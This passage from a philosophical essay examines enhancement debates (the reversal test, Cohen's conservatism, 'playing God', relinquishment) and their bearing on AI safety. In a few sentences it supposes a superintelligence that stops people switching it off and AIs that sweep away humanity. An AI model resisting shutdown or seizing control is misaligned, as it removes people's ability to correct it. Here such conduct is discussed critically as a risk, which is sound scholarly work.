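Someone who doesn't know what the curve looks like can still defend the status quo by appealing to risk. If a step might bring a small gain or a very large loss, it is prudent to stay put. Bostrom and Ord accept this, but insist that unexpected gains be counted along with unexpected losses. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans with much smaller brains, debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. They also argue that cleverer people might be better at preventing pandemics and other catastrophes, so people who want to reduce overall risk could have a reason to develop enhancement as soon as possible. They cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk for this point.

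Some philosophers hold that we should benefit people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, and that we have no general reason to create happier people instead. On this view, the size of an enhancement matters. A moderate increase in intelligence leaves the same person better off, and hardly anyone would choose to become slightly less intelligent. A very large increase might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person they were. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change just as deeply when they grow up, and nobody regrets it. But an adult has many more settled projects and attachments to lose than a small child does.

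Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way for objectors to meet the burden of proof, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. Even by Bostrom and Ord's account, the test's result depends on which trait is being changed.

### The contaminated water supply

Costs and risks are hard to weigh, and the same bias may affect the weighing. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a double reversal test, which they illustrate with a story:

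1. A chemical gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage.
2. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it.
3. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident.
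4. They could prevent this by pouring more poison into the water. Surely they shouldn't.
5. But leaving the water clean has the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned. If the result is good in the story, there is a strong case that it would be good for us.

"The status quo" can mean the present level of intelligence or whatever happens when nobody intervenes. Taking the therapy in the story preserves the status quo in the first sense, and refusing to add poison preserves it in the second. Someone who approves of both choices ends up with a more intelligent population without ever having chosen change. Her judgement at step 4 should already reflect all her beliefs about evolution, transition costs, risk and personal identity, so she can't raise them later as separate objections.

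This is a strong argument against an objection about outcomes. It is weaker against someone who thinks that making a change is morally different from letting one happen, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Part of the reaction at step 4 may also have nothing to do with intelligence, because poisoning a reservoir is horrible whatever the purpose.

### Yudkowsky's "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism"

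Yudkowsky used the same kind of argument for general readers in a 2007 essay, "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism". He says it is good to pull a six-year-old girl off the railway tracks, or to cure a 45-year-old man of a debilitating disease. He argues that it should then also be good to save a 95-year-old woman from dying of old age, or to restore a 120-year-old to full vigour, if medicine ever makes this possible. In his view, anyone who disagrees has to say at what age life stops being worth saving, and why.

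He treats intelligence the same way. A boy of nine has an IQ of 120, and lead in his surroundings or a brain disease will gradually bring it down to 110. Protecting him is obviously good. His sister has an IQ of 110, and a treatment without side effects could gradually raise it to 120. Either 120 is the better score and she should get the treatment, or 110 is better and we should be lowering her brother's.

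Yudkowsky goes further than Bostrom and Ord by arguing that the goodness of life and health has no upper limit, since a limit would be a special case and therefore inelegant. But many good things have a best amount. Warmth is good for a person up to a point and then kills her, and a theory that left out that point for simplicity would be worse. His case is stronger for years of healthy life, which most people go on wanting, than for intelligence, whose value depends partly on how a person uses it.

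In the essay, Yudkowsky also argues that the date of a technology's invention is morally irrelevant, so a stretcher, penicillin, gene therapy and nanotechnology are all equally acceptable if they save a life. This seems right as a moral principle, but the date still matters as evidence, because doctors have had decades to learn what penicillin does to people and have no such record for a new drug. Yudkowsky's examples assume there are no side effects, so they don't conflict with this, but someone who took the principle as practical advice would be too relaxed about untried inventions. The principle rules out objecting to a technology because it is new, but not because it is dangerous, so Yudkowsky could believe it and still warn people about AI.

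### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

The most important philosophical answer to Bostrom and Ord came from G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford. His posthumous essay *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. If he was right, people can reasonably prefer the present state of affairs without believing that it is optimal.

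Cohen thought people who care only about the amount of value in the world treat valuable things as containers for it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's David. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed the statue to make an even more beautiful Eve from its rare material. Cohen would object, because the David matters as the particular thing it is. Other things matter because of their relation to us, like a wedding dress that its owner wouldn't exchange for a finer one. Cohen applied both thoughts to human beings. Even if a genetic technique could remove envy, he would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they help make us the creatures we cherish.

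In one way this is a better defence of human nature than Fukuyama's, because Fukuyama had to find something in the species important enough to be the basis of equal rights. On Cohen's view, we have reason to preserve our nature because it is the one that exists, so it doesn't matter, as Pugh and his co-authors point out, that blind evolution produced it and might have produced another.

Cohen believed that his view fell outside the reversal test, since Bostrom and Ord were concerned only with consequences. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, disagreed but thought Cohen's principle could help an objector pass the test. A world may be better in one respect because its people do what they have reason to do, including preserving valuable things. If raising and lowering intelligence would each damage something valuable, such as our existing ways of life,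 that explains why a change in either direction looks worse than no change.

On the curve, the principle adds a bonus to society's current position, wherever that is. A society at 5 gains three points by moving to 6, so it should stay only if preserving what it has is worth more than three points. Nebel therefore calls this a "partial rescue". Cohen gave no figure. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes an early draft in which Cohen declines to say how far his principle should prevail when it conflicts with others.

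The bonus also does not apply to every existing arrangement. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, without accidents or expense. Many people would see no reason to refuse merely because people there now drive on the left.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu accept much of Cohen's view but deny that it supports a general objection to enhancement. They argue that improving a thing is different from replacing it. All Souls remained the same college after it installed electricity, but a glass tower in the main quad would have spoiled it. A drug that stops a man's mind from fading in old age preserves something valuable, and so might a drug that reduces a husband's pathological envy and saves his marriage. Cohen also thought that justice always overrides the conservative bias, and that it is unjust for people to have less because of bad luck. Since talent is largely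 luck, his own egalitarianism might require enhancement for those born with less talent. His view still supports an objection to radical changes that break with a thing's history. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu call acceptable changes "organic" and admit that the notion is hard to make precise.

Other philosophers have tried to explain Cohen's examples without his principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that a consequentialist can count historical significance as part of an object's value, so the old statue may be worth more than the new one. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the pain people feel when they lose things they have become attached to. If that pain fully explains Cohen's examples, an objection to enhancement based on them amounts to something like a transition cost, which Bostrom and Ord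 had already allowed for.

Nebel later doubted Cohen's version too. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel observes that nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. If All Souls had just become a Christian rock label, Cohen's principle would give us reason to keep the label, provided it had some value of its own, and no reason to restore the college. Nebel suggests that we should preserve a thing worth caring about when, and because, its survival is good for that thing. This principle provides a much weaker objection to enhancement, because a beneficial treatment is good for the person who receives it. It still provides a strong objection to destroying someone to make room for a better successor, since the successor's good life does not benefit the person destroyed.

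### From cleverer people to superintelligence

The reversal test is familiar in the communities where AI safety developed. LessWrong's *Reversal test* explains it with an example about lifespan. *Reversal test* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, cites a 2012 checklist of rationality habits by Anna Salamon, who had worked at the Singularity Institute. A reader who learned the test there could apply it to a proposal to stop AI at its present level. Anyone who thinks more capable machines would be bad would then have to say whether less capable ones would be better and, if not, why today's level is the right one.

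This is a poor argument for building superintelligence, partly because, as Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote, the test is less conclusive for very large changes. The curve shows why. A society at 5 has a value of 96 and would do better at 6, but its value would fall to 91 if it jumped to 10 and to 51 if it dropped to 0. Somebody who rejects both jumps is correct, even though 5 is not a peak. Similarly, a person can oppose superintelligence and have no wish to return to a world without computers, without being biased.

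Superintelligence may also be impossible to undo. In the story of the water supply, people are still in charge many years after the therapy and can decide whether to reverse its effect. A superintelligence with aims of its own might prevent anyone from switching it off, leaving people no such decision to make. Waiting therefore has a value that the test doesn't measure, because people can still build the machine later, when they know more. Someone can want to wait without thinking the present is best, but someone who wanted never to build it would have to answer Bostrom and Ord's point about benefits that nobody can yet foresee.

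The *Australopithecus* example is less reassuring when applied to superintelligence. In the original story the tribe itself becomes intelligent, so it and its descendants enjoy the music and the jokes. Building a superintelligence is more like inviting modern humans to move into the valley. They might be generous, or they might take the land, and if the tribe died out, the newcomers' civilisation would not compensate it. Cohen's and Nebel's principles both give a reason not to replace the tribe, even if the newcomers' lives are better. They therefore provide an objection to replacing humanity that Bostrom and Hughes's account of moral status alone did not.

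The test works much better on the speed of AI development, because speed is a continuous parameter that companies and governments can in principle change a little and then change back. Anyone who thinks that both slower and faster progress would be worse has to explain why the present speed, which is largely a result of competition and available money, happens to be best. They might point to the difficulty of getting rivals to slow down together, which is a kind of transition cost. People who want slower or faster progress don't face that burden, because they don't think the present speed is right.

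## "Playing God": the objection and its use in AI safety

The reversal test only applies to claims about outcomes, but people who accuse scientists of "playing God" are often making a different claim. Someone might expect a technology to work perfectly and still think humans had no right to build it.

The phrase "playing God" covers at least three objections. The first is that some decisions, such as what kinds of creature should exist, belong to God, and people who make them overstep their place. The second is that wanting to control everything is a vice, even in someone who controls things well. The third is that people who change a complex system they don't understand will probably do damage. A religious critic may hold all three, but they call for different responses, since more research could answer the third objection but not the first.

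The best-known texts in AI safety fit fairly well with a simple account in which the field's founders, like other transhumanists, rejected the objections about trespass and mastery and based their own warnings about AI on how little anyone understands.

### Trespass and overconfidence

The trespass objection depends on a boundary between God's decisions and ours, and it is hard to draw one that fits ordinary practice. David Hume argued in his eighteenth-century essay on suicide that if shortening a life invades God's province, then so does lengthening one by turning aside a stone that is about to fall on your head.

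Religious traditions don't agree on the border either. The American psychologists Waytz and Young give examples in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (2019). A strict reading of the Islamic doctrine of God's oneness would forbid people from taking on God's role, but Sufis allow them to take on divine traits so that God can act through them. Lutherans teach that believers carry out God's will through their own actions. A believer can reply that her scripture settles where the border is, but this gives people who don't accept that scripture no reason to agree.

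The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that the complaint can make sense without religion. His essay "Playing God" appeared in *Human Enhancement*, the 2009 collection that Bostrom edited with Savulescu. Believers traditionally describe God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. On Coady's analysis, people play God when they act with more confidence in their own knowledge, power or virtue than human beings can justify, and an atheist can make that criticism too. The analysis also helps to explain why the complaints about character and ignorance so often come together, since overconfidence is a fault of character that leads to mistakes. But a careful team that had tested its work and left room for error would not be overconfident, so it would not be playing God in Coady's sense, although it might still have the vice that Sandel describes.

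### Sandel on mastery and gifts

Sandel's argument began inside the President's Council. He wrote a paper for its enhancement project two years before he published the essay, according to *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, a New York Sun review by a former member of the Council's staff.

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, first sets aside several familiar objections. Designing a child doesn't take away a choice she would otherwise have had, because nobody chooses their own genes. Genetic enhancement wouldn't make sport unfair if it were safe and open to all, since some athletes already inherit better bodies than others. To isolate the unease that remains, he describes a Virginia clinic that sorted sperm so that couples could choose a child's sex. It did this before conception, so it raised no question about embryos. It also accepted only couples who already had more children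 of the other sex, so it didn't add to a general shortage of girls. Anyone still uneasy about the clinic therefore needs a reason other than these objections.

Sandel argues that enhancement expresses a "drive to mastery", a wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. In his view, people with this drive lose sight of the giftedness of life, by which he means that their talents are not wholly their own doing and that the world is not open to every use they might want to make of it. He grants that appreciating this giftedness is partly a religious attitude but thinks that people without a religion can share it.

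Sandel thinks Kass gives too much weight to effort when he worries that a drug makes an athlete's success less her own. Fans admired Pete Rose, who became a great baseball player through grit despite modest natural gifts, and they also admired Joe DiMaggio, who played with seemingly effortless grace. But the point of sport is excellence, and nobody believes that a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract. In Sandel's view, an enhanced athlete extends his striving to his own genes and spoils a practice that is partly meant to honour natural talent.

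The example about parents is more important to the argument. People choose their friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they don't choose their children, so parents learn what the theologian William F. May called "openness to the unbidden". May distinguished accepting love, which affirms a child as he is, from transforming love, which tries to improve him, and he thought each corrects the excesses of the other. Parents who selected genes for musical talent would be letting transforming love override accepting love, even if they left the child free to give up the piano. An obvious reply is that parents already pay for piano lessons, tutors and tennis camps. Sandel agrees that this is similar in spirit to selecting genes, and concludes that high-pressure child-rearing is objectionable too.

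Sandel also gives a social version of the argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to creation. A coach who now blames a player for being out of position might one day blame him for being too short. If successful people had chosen their talents, they would find it harder to see those talents as luck and might feel they owed less to people who had done badly. Sandel compares this with insurance, where healthy people share the costs of the sick partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If genetic tests could predict this reliably, people with good genes would leave the pool and everyone else's premiums would rise sharply.

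### What Kamm and others replied

The moral philosopher Frances Kamm published the best-known reply in 2005. Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection*, explains that Kamm first distinguished three ways of wanting mastery. Most people who want mastery see it as a means to something else, such as a healthy child, and they plainly value things outside their own will. Others want it for its own sake but have other aims too, and they can still be glad of good things that arrive without their effort. The rest want nothing except mastery. Kamm imagined a scientist of this kind who seeks a cure for congenital blindness only because he wants to dominate nature. He may not be admirable, but it is surely permissible for him to find the cure.

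Kamm's example shows that a bad motive doesn't make an act wrong, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban enhancement on Sandel's grounds, but the motive may still do harm. In the 2007 book version, Sandel replied that he was criticising a habit of mind he expected to spread through a society where enhancement was normal, not accusing everyone who uses enhancement of a sinful motive. He added that people who alter their own nature to meet the demands of a competitive world have given up on changing the world, which he called the deepest form of disempowerment.

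The claim about habits is partly a prediction, so it needs evidence, and Sandel has little. Kurtulmuş draws on the bioethicist Allen Buchanan to argue that chance would still affect people's lives even if parents had perfect control over genes. Two people with equal endowments can have very different lives, and a child's environment also affects how she turns out. Parents would therefore still have many occasions for openness to the unbidden, and successful people would still have luck to be grateful for. Kurtulmuş takes the remark about disempowerment more seriously. He reads it as a point about identity, that nobody could be open to every possible enhancement and remain a person. The legal scholar John Danaher accepts that social solidarity is valuable but warns against overestimating how valuable it is.

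Sandel's argument is also very general. *Enhancement and human nature* (2009), a short reply in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, points out that "enhancement" covers so many interventions that a single moral case for or against all of them is implausible. It concludes that Sandel has identified a real worry about some enhancements by some parents, which seems right. His description of the overbearing parent is convincing because most readers have met one, but an old man who takes a pill to improve his memory has little in common with that parent.

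### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg took the warning about ignorance more seriously than the other objections. In "The Wisdom of Nature", a chapter in the same 2009 collection as Coady's essay, they accepted that the human body is an extremely complex system and interventions in such systems often fail or backfire. Their method for identifying which interventions are likely to fail or backfire starts from what they called the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a proposed change would really be an improvement, why haven't we already evolved that way?

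They described three kinds of good answer, which build on the conditions that Bostrom and Ord had set for trusting evolution:

1. The trade-offs have changed, as they have for a brain that needs more food.
2. Evolution's standard of success differs from ours. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, so it had no reason to give people reliable control over their own fertility, although many of them want it.
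3. Evolution couldn't get there. It has no foresight, it works by small steps, and it may not have had time to adjust to recent conditions.

The appendix illustrates how evolution can fail to reach a better design. It has only a limited use in the immune system, and before surgery existed an inflamed appendix often killed young people, so our ancestors would probably have done better without one. But Bostrom and Sandberg cite evidence that a small appendix becomes inflamed more easily than a large one. A mutation that shrank it slightly would have made its carriers more likely to die, so natural selection would have removed the mutation. In the terms of the reversal test, the present appendix is on a low peak, with a valley between it and the higher peak of having no appendix. A surgeon can bypass the valley, which evolution can't cross, by removing the whole organ in an hour.

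If nobody can give a good answer of any of these kinds, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspicion, because the change probably has an unnoticed drawback. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to enhance, whereas the reversal test put it on the person who objected. The method is only as reliable as the evolutionary explanations used in it, and it is easy to make up a plausible story about the Stone Age. Still, it improves on telling people not to tamper with nature, because it gives different answers for removing an appendix and for, say, enlarging a heart.

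### Experiments on aversion to playing God

Waytz and Young carried out what they believe were the first systematic experiments on how people react to the idea of playing God. All participants lived in the United States and took part online. In one study, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable each procedure was. Procedures that were rated higher for playing God tended to be rated less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.50. Because different people gave the two ratings, nobody could have adjusted one to match the other.

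In another study, 365 people gave both ratings for four practices. People who thought that a practice involved playing God tended to find it less acceptable, but the strength of the relationship varied a good deal:

| Practice | Correlation between "playing God" and moral acceptability |
|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | −0.45 |
| Vaccinating children | −0.43 |
| Drones that operate autonomously to fire missiles | −0.25 |
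| Technologies and energy sources that cause climate change | −0.17 |

The wording may explain part of this result. Waytz and Young told these participants that playing God includes interfering in matters beyond the "appropriate" sphere of human influence, so anyone who agrees that a practice does this has almost said that it is wrong.

Waytz and Young also wrote a seven-item questionnaire to measure how strongly a person dislikes playing God, and tested whether it predicted choices about money. Among 304 people, those with higher scores wanted to give less to the National Science Foundation (a standardised coefficient of −0.30) and more to the Department of Defense (0.21), so they were not simply hostile to government spending. In a later study, 306 people divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency, one of which promotes genetically modified "golden rice". Participants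 were told that the rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates had endorsed it. People with higher scores still gave a smaller share to the golden rice charity, though the effect was small (−0.13). Religiosity, belief in God and political ideology didn't account for the main results, which fits Coady's view that the complaint need not be religious.

Waytz and Young tried to separate the aversion to playing God from ordinary caution. They described two procedures to 494 people, an established one with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. On seven-point scales, participants thought the new procedure involved slightly more playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and was slightly less acceptable (5.08 against 5.26). A follow-up with 903 people found the same pattern for science but not for the sentencing of drug offenders, where participants found the new practice more acceptable.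 Waytz and Young conclude that people are averse to more than risk or novelty. But participants who were told only about the known risks could reasonably suspect that a new way of manipulating human cells has undiscovered dangers. A new sentencing rule is less likely to have them. The results therefore fit the warning about ignorance roughly as well as they fit a special aversion to playing God.

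In the last study, people wrote about a time when they or somebody else had played God, or about cooking a meal, and then rated the 19 procedures. The two groups who wrote about playing God found the procedures more acceptable, with averages of 4.06 and 4.04, compared with 3.82 for the cooking group. Their examples of playing God included killing garden insects, giving birth and running a small business. Waytz and Young left out participants who couldn't think of an example, so the final groups were unequal, but they report that this doesn't explain the difference.

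None of the experiments included a question about AI itself, and the closest item was about armed drones. Waytz and Young expect the aversion to affect public opposition to AI and robots. They hope that understanding it will help soften that opposition, but their data can't show whether the opposition should be softened.

### Playing God in Bostrom and Yudkowsky

In a 2005 statement of transhumanist values, Bostrom presented his outlook as an alternative to the usual warnings against playing God, interfering with nature and showing hubris. He didn't address these warnings individually, and seems to have thought them all equally unhelpful. But he also wrote that transhumanism doesn't imply optimism about technology, that misuse could even cause the extinction of intelligent life, and that avoiding such a catastrophe matters more than any other part of the transhumanist project. The essay is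 good evidence for the simple account, because Bostrom dismisses the worries about trespass and mastery but keeps the worry about a terrible mistake.

Yudkowsky's writing from the same period is harder to classify. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asked what the builders of a superintelligence should tell it to do. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is inside. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B wouldn't help Fred by giving him box A. Similarly, he argued, the AI should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. If those wishes were too uncertain or contradictory to predict, a young AI should leave the problem for a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

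Much of the essay warns about ignorance. Yudkowsky expects most careless builders to kill everyone by accident, for example by training an AI to make people smile and getting a solar system full of tiny smiling faces. He also attacks people who want to give an AI a short list of moral principles. People have hundreds of separate drives, he says, so a list of ten would leave out nearly everything they care about, and an AI that followed it might keep them safe but take away their liberty. This resembles Bostrom and Sandberg's respect for evolved complexity, applied to human values instead of the body. Their challenge is little help with AI, because it applies only to things that evolved, and machines didn't.

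Other parts of the essay don't fit the simple account. Yudkowsky says that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who have no right to a larger vote than anyone else and must avoid hijacking humanity's destiny. He is partly worried about mistakes, since one small team is likely to have moral blind spots. But he is also objecting to the programmers' lack of authority, because even a programmer who knew exactly what would happen would have no right to decide for everybody else. This objection has the same structure as the one about trespass, except that the decision belongs to humanity instead of God. He also counts it as an advantage of his plan that people never hand their destiny to "an external god", though he would accept one if the alternative were death.

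Yudkowsky also criticises character, much as Coady does. He is dismayed by people who plan an AI's morality without any fear of being wrong, and by those who admit they are fallible and then carry on as before. To test his own impartiality, he imagines terrorists programming a superintelligence who sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. He asks what advice he would give them, then tries to follow it himself. But he thinks hubris is bad because it leads to disaster and unfairness. Sandel thinks the drive to mastery is bad even when it succeeds, and nothing in the essay suggests that Yudkowsky agrees. Yudkowsky hopes the AI will be able to replace basic rules of life, including the rule that people grow old and die.

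He also does not treat horror at the future as a reason to stop, as Kass might have. He expects even a very good future to include something that would horrify people today, just as much of the modern United States would have horrified Americans in 1800. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he worries about giving people from the past a veto over the future.

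A critic who shares Sandel's concern could object that the plan restrains the programmers only after they have made the enormous decisions of how to interpret humanity's wishes and when to start the machine. Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision, but argues that someone will probably build a superintelligence, so the people who do it should be as fair as they can. This defence is reasonable if nobody can prevent a superintelligence from being built, but much weaker otherwise.

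It is also doubtful that Yudkowsky learned his caution from the enhancement debate, since he traces it to his own mistake. At sixteen he believed he only needed to create a powerful self-improving system and release it, and he did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

### Carlsmith on nature and control

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, examined these attitudes in a 2024 series of essays called "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.) He thinks much writing on AI risk depends on "deep atheism", a fundamental distrust both of nature and of intelligence by itself. A deep atheist doesn't expect things to go well unless someone with good values makes them go well, and so is likely to want a lot of control.

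Carlsmith's *On green* describes what this outlook tends to miss. He borrows the colours of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which blue roughly represents knowledge, black power, and green nature, tradition and a willingness to let things be. His model of green is the wizard Ogion in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who could stop the rain but lets it fall. Effective altruists and rationalists, the two communities that had paid most attention to AI risk, usually regard green as a mistake. They see disease and the suffering of wild animals where people drawn to green see harmony.

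Carlsmith's best evidence is Yudkowsky's 2009 story "The Sword of the Good". Its wizards oppose an enormously powerful spell because it would destroy the balance of nature. The Lord of Dark, who wants to cast it, replies that wizards only talk about balance when they don't want to help the starving and the sick. The hero comes to agree and kills the wizard who had warned against the spell. After a magic sword shows that the Lord of Dark's intentions are good, the hero lets him take control of the world. Carlsmith reads the spell as a metaphor for AGI. He sympathises with the complaint about the wizards but is alarmed that anyone would give one man unaccountable power because he means well. In Coady's terms, the hero has far too much confidence in the Lord of Dark's virtue. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may have wanted readers to have this doubt, and notes that Yudkowsky's actual proposal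 for AI included everyone.

The story supports the claim that the field rejected Sandel's kind of objection, but Carlsmith also finds something like it in the field's own fears. Yudkowsky fears an AI that optimises too hard and, like an invasive species, sweeps away everything that already exists. Researchers have tried to design AIs that accept correction, have little impact on their surroundings or stop short of extreme solutions. Carlsmith sees this as an attempt to put some green into machines, and says Yudkowsky has largely given up on it because he thinks such restraint is unnatural for a very capable agent.

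Carlsmith thinks green is more than a poetic warning about ignorance, as a defender of the simple account might describe it, though he agrees that it urges people to remember how little they know. He feels that there is something wrong with casually cutting down an ancient redwood for timber. This feeling doesn't seem to depend on the tree's usefulness or on any belief that it is conscious, and complete knowledge of forests wouldn't remove it. He also argues that people don't always want more control. Someone who controlled everything would have nobody to love, for instance, because love needs another person who can surprise you.

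This is close to Sandel's openness to the unbidden, and it has a similar weakness. Carlsmith admits that he can't say exactly what respect for the redwood consists of, and that it may be incoherent or a form of status quo bias. The argument about love is easier to defend, because it rests on a specific good that complete control would destroy.

The difference between these views would matter in practice if AI research succeeded. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have most of the knowledge that people now lack, and the warning about ignorance would then give no reason to hold back. Carlsmith suspects that people with so much knowledge and power would need green's virtues more than ever. But he doesn't conclude that they should leave the world as it is, and he thinks we should aim for something far better than the modest society Le Guin hoped for, which conserves its resources and lives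 in peace with its neighbours.

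## Whether a technology can be given up

Most objections to enhancement, if correct, are reasons not to build something. Deciding not to build it is only useful if people can keep to the decision, and many transhumanists thought they couldn't. They believed somebody would sooner or later build any sufficiently useful technology, whether or not it ought to exist. The opposing policy is relinquishment, the deliberate choice not to develop a technology or pursue a line of research because of its dangers. Its best-known advocate wrote about robots, viruses and very small machines, and the founders of AI safety developed their own policy partly in reply to him.

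### Joy's case for relinquishment

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) and nanotechnology (building machines from individual atoms and molecules). All three might produce things that copy themselves. An engineered virus or a tiny self-copying machine could go on multiplying after a single laboratory accident, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get, whereas creating the new dangers might require little more than knowledge.

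Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. People could settle in space, but that would leave most of humanity behind, and the danger might follow the settlers. They could also build defences, and Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had proposed nanomachines that would work like an immune system for all life on Earth. Joy replied that these might attack the living things they were supposed to protect, as immune systems sometimes do. He concluded that the only realistic choice was to limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

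Joy took his main warning from the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos began work because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered. He drew hope mainly from the American decision to give up biological weapons, which came before the international convention of 1972. In Joy's account, the United States saw that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. This is the best argument in the essay, because it gives the leading country a selfish reason to stop, and it applies to anything that is hard to invent and easy to copy.

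The precedent is weaker than Joy makes it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Joy knew that checking compliance would be hard. He said it would take a system like the one for biological weapons "on an unprecedented scale", with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, as well as scientists willing to report their colleagues. But that system hardly existed for biological weapons, since the convention had no inspectors. The generals also lost little by giving up germ warfare, while the technologies on Joy's list were expected to bring cures and large profits.

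### McKibben's examples of refusal

McKibben's *Enough* (2003) is more about why an engineered life would feel pointless than about catastrophe. He describes running a marathon and asks what the achievement would mean to a runner whose parents had bought her the genes for endurance. He accepts gene therapy that treats a sick person's own body but opposes germline engineering. Like other critics, he expects parents to feel pressure to keep up, and he adds that every engineered child would soon be out of date, like an old version of Windows. He therefore wants society, rather than individual parents, to decide that it already has enough technology of this kind.

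He gave three examples to show that societies can refuse a technology. Ming China ended its great ocean voyages in the fifteenth century and let the fleet decay. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns largely gave up guns, which its craftsmen had been making in large numbers. The Amish still judge each new device by how it would affect their community, which is why many of them share a telephone in a shed instead of having one in the house.

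The Chinese and Japanese examples show that a strong government can roll back the use of a powerful technology while it has no rival nearby. Foreign warships later exposed the resulting military weakness, in China in the 1840s and in Japan in 1853. The Japanese refusal was also less complete than is usually told, since villagers kept many guns to scare animals away from their crops. The Amish are closer to what McKibben wanted, because they choose deliberately and keep reviewing their choices, but they govern only themselves. A community can protect its own way of life by refusing to engineer its children, whatever its neighbours do, but refusing to make a virus or a superintelligence doesn't protect it from one that somebody else has made. McKibben's examples therefore support his own claim about enhancement better than they support Joy's about self-copying machines.

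### Kurzweil and More

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasting the Singularity, accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that broad relinquishment would mean giving up nearly all technical progress, because the dangerous technologies result from thousands of small, useful steps in medicine and computing. He thought that only a totalitarian state could enforce it, and that even then the least responsible people would continue the work in secret. He instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as guidelines from Drexler's Foresight Institute against nanotechnologists building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

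Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less than the titles of their works suggest. In October 2005 they wrote an article together in the *New York Times* criticising the American government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Both men thought some knowledge was too dangerous to spread. Kurzweil's narrower policy works well when the dangerous part is easy to separate from the rest, as a virus's genome is. It is harder to apply to AI, where the same research may make a program both more useful and more dangerous.

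Max More replied to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on the Extropy Institute's website in May 2000. He called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already studied the subject in depth. In 2004, after the institute held an online conference in response to *Beyond Therapy*, More drew up the Proactionary Principle. The name plays on the precautionary principle, under which a threat of serious harm can justify restricting an activity before the science is settled. More put the burden of proof on the people who want the restriction. He asked them to rely on evidence rather than public fears, to keep any restriction in proportion to the danger, and to count the benefits that would be lost.

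Lost benefits should count, since patients can die waiting for a drug as well as from taking it. But it is unclear what the principle implies about superintelligence. Max More ranked immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible harms above temporary ones. In 2004 the danger from superintelligence looked distant and uncertain, which lowered its priority, but also irreversible, which raised it. The principle also assumes that people can experiment and correct their mistakes, which they couldn't do if the first mistake killed everyone.

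### Bostrom on changing the order

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) is about irreversible mistakes. Bostrom thanked Joy among others for discussions, and he was at least as frightened as Joy of self-copying nanomachines. But he thought it "probably impossible" to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world has many independent powers and little surveillance, so some people will evade a ban if the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. Such a ban is still good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little damage, but not for a machine that could consume the natural world after one escape.

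He later generalized this into the "technological completion conjecture" in his essay "The Future of Humanity" (2009). The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. It sets no deadline, so a society could hold back a technology for two hundred years without refuting it. Even someone who accepts the conjecture could therefore have good reason to support a ban.

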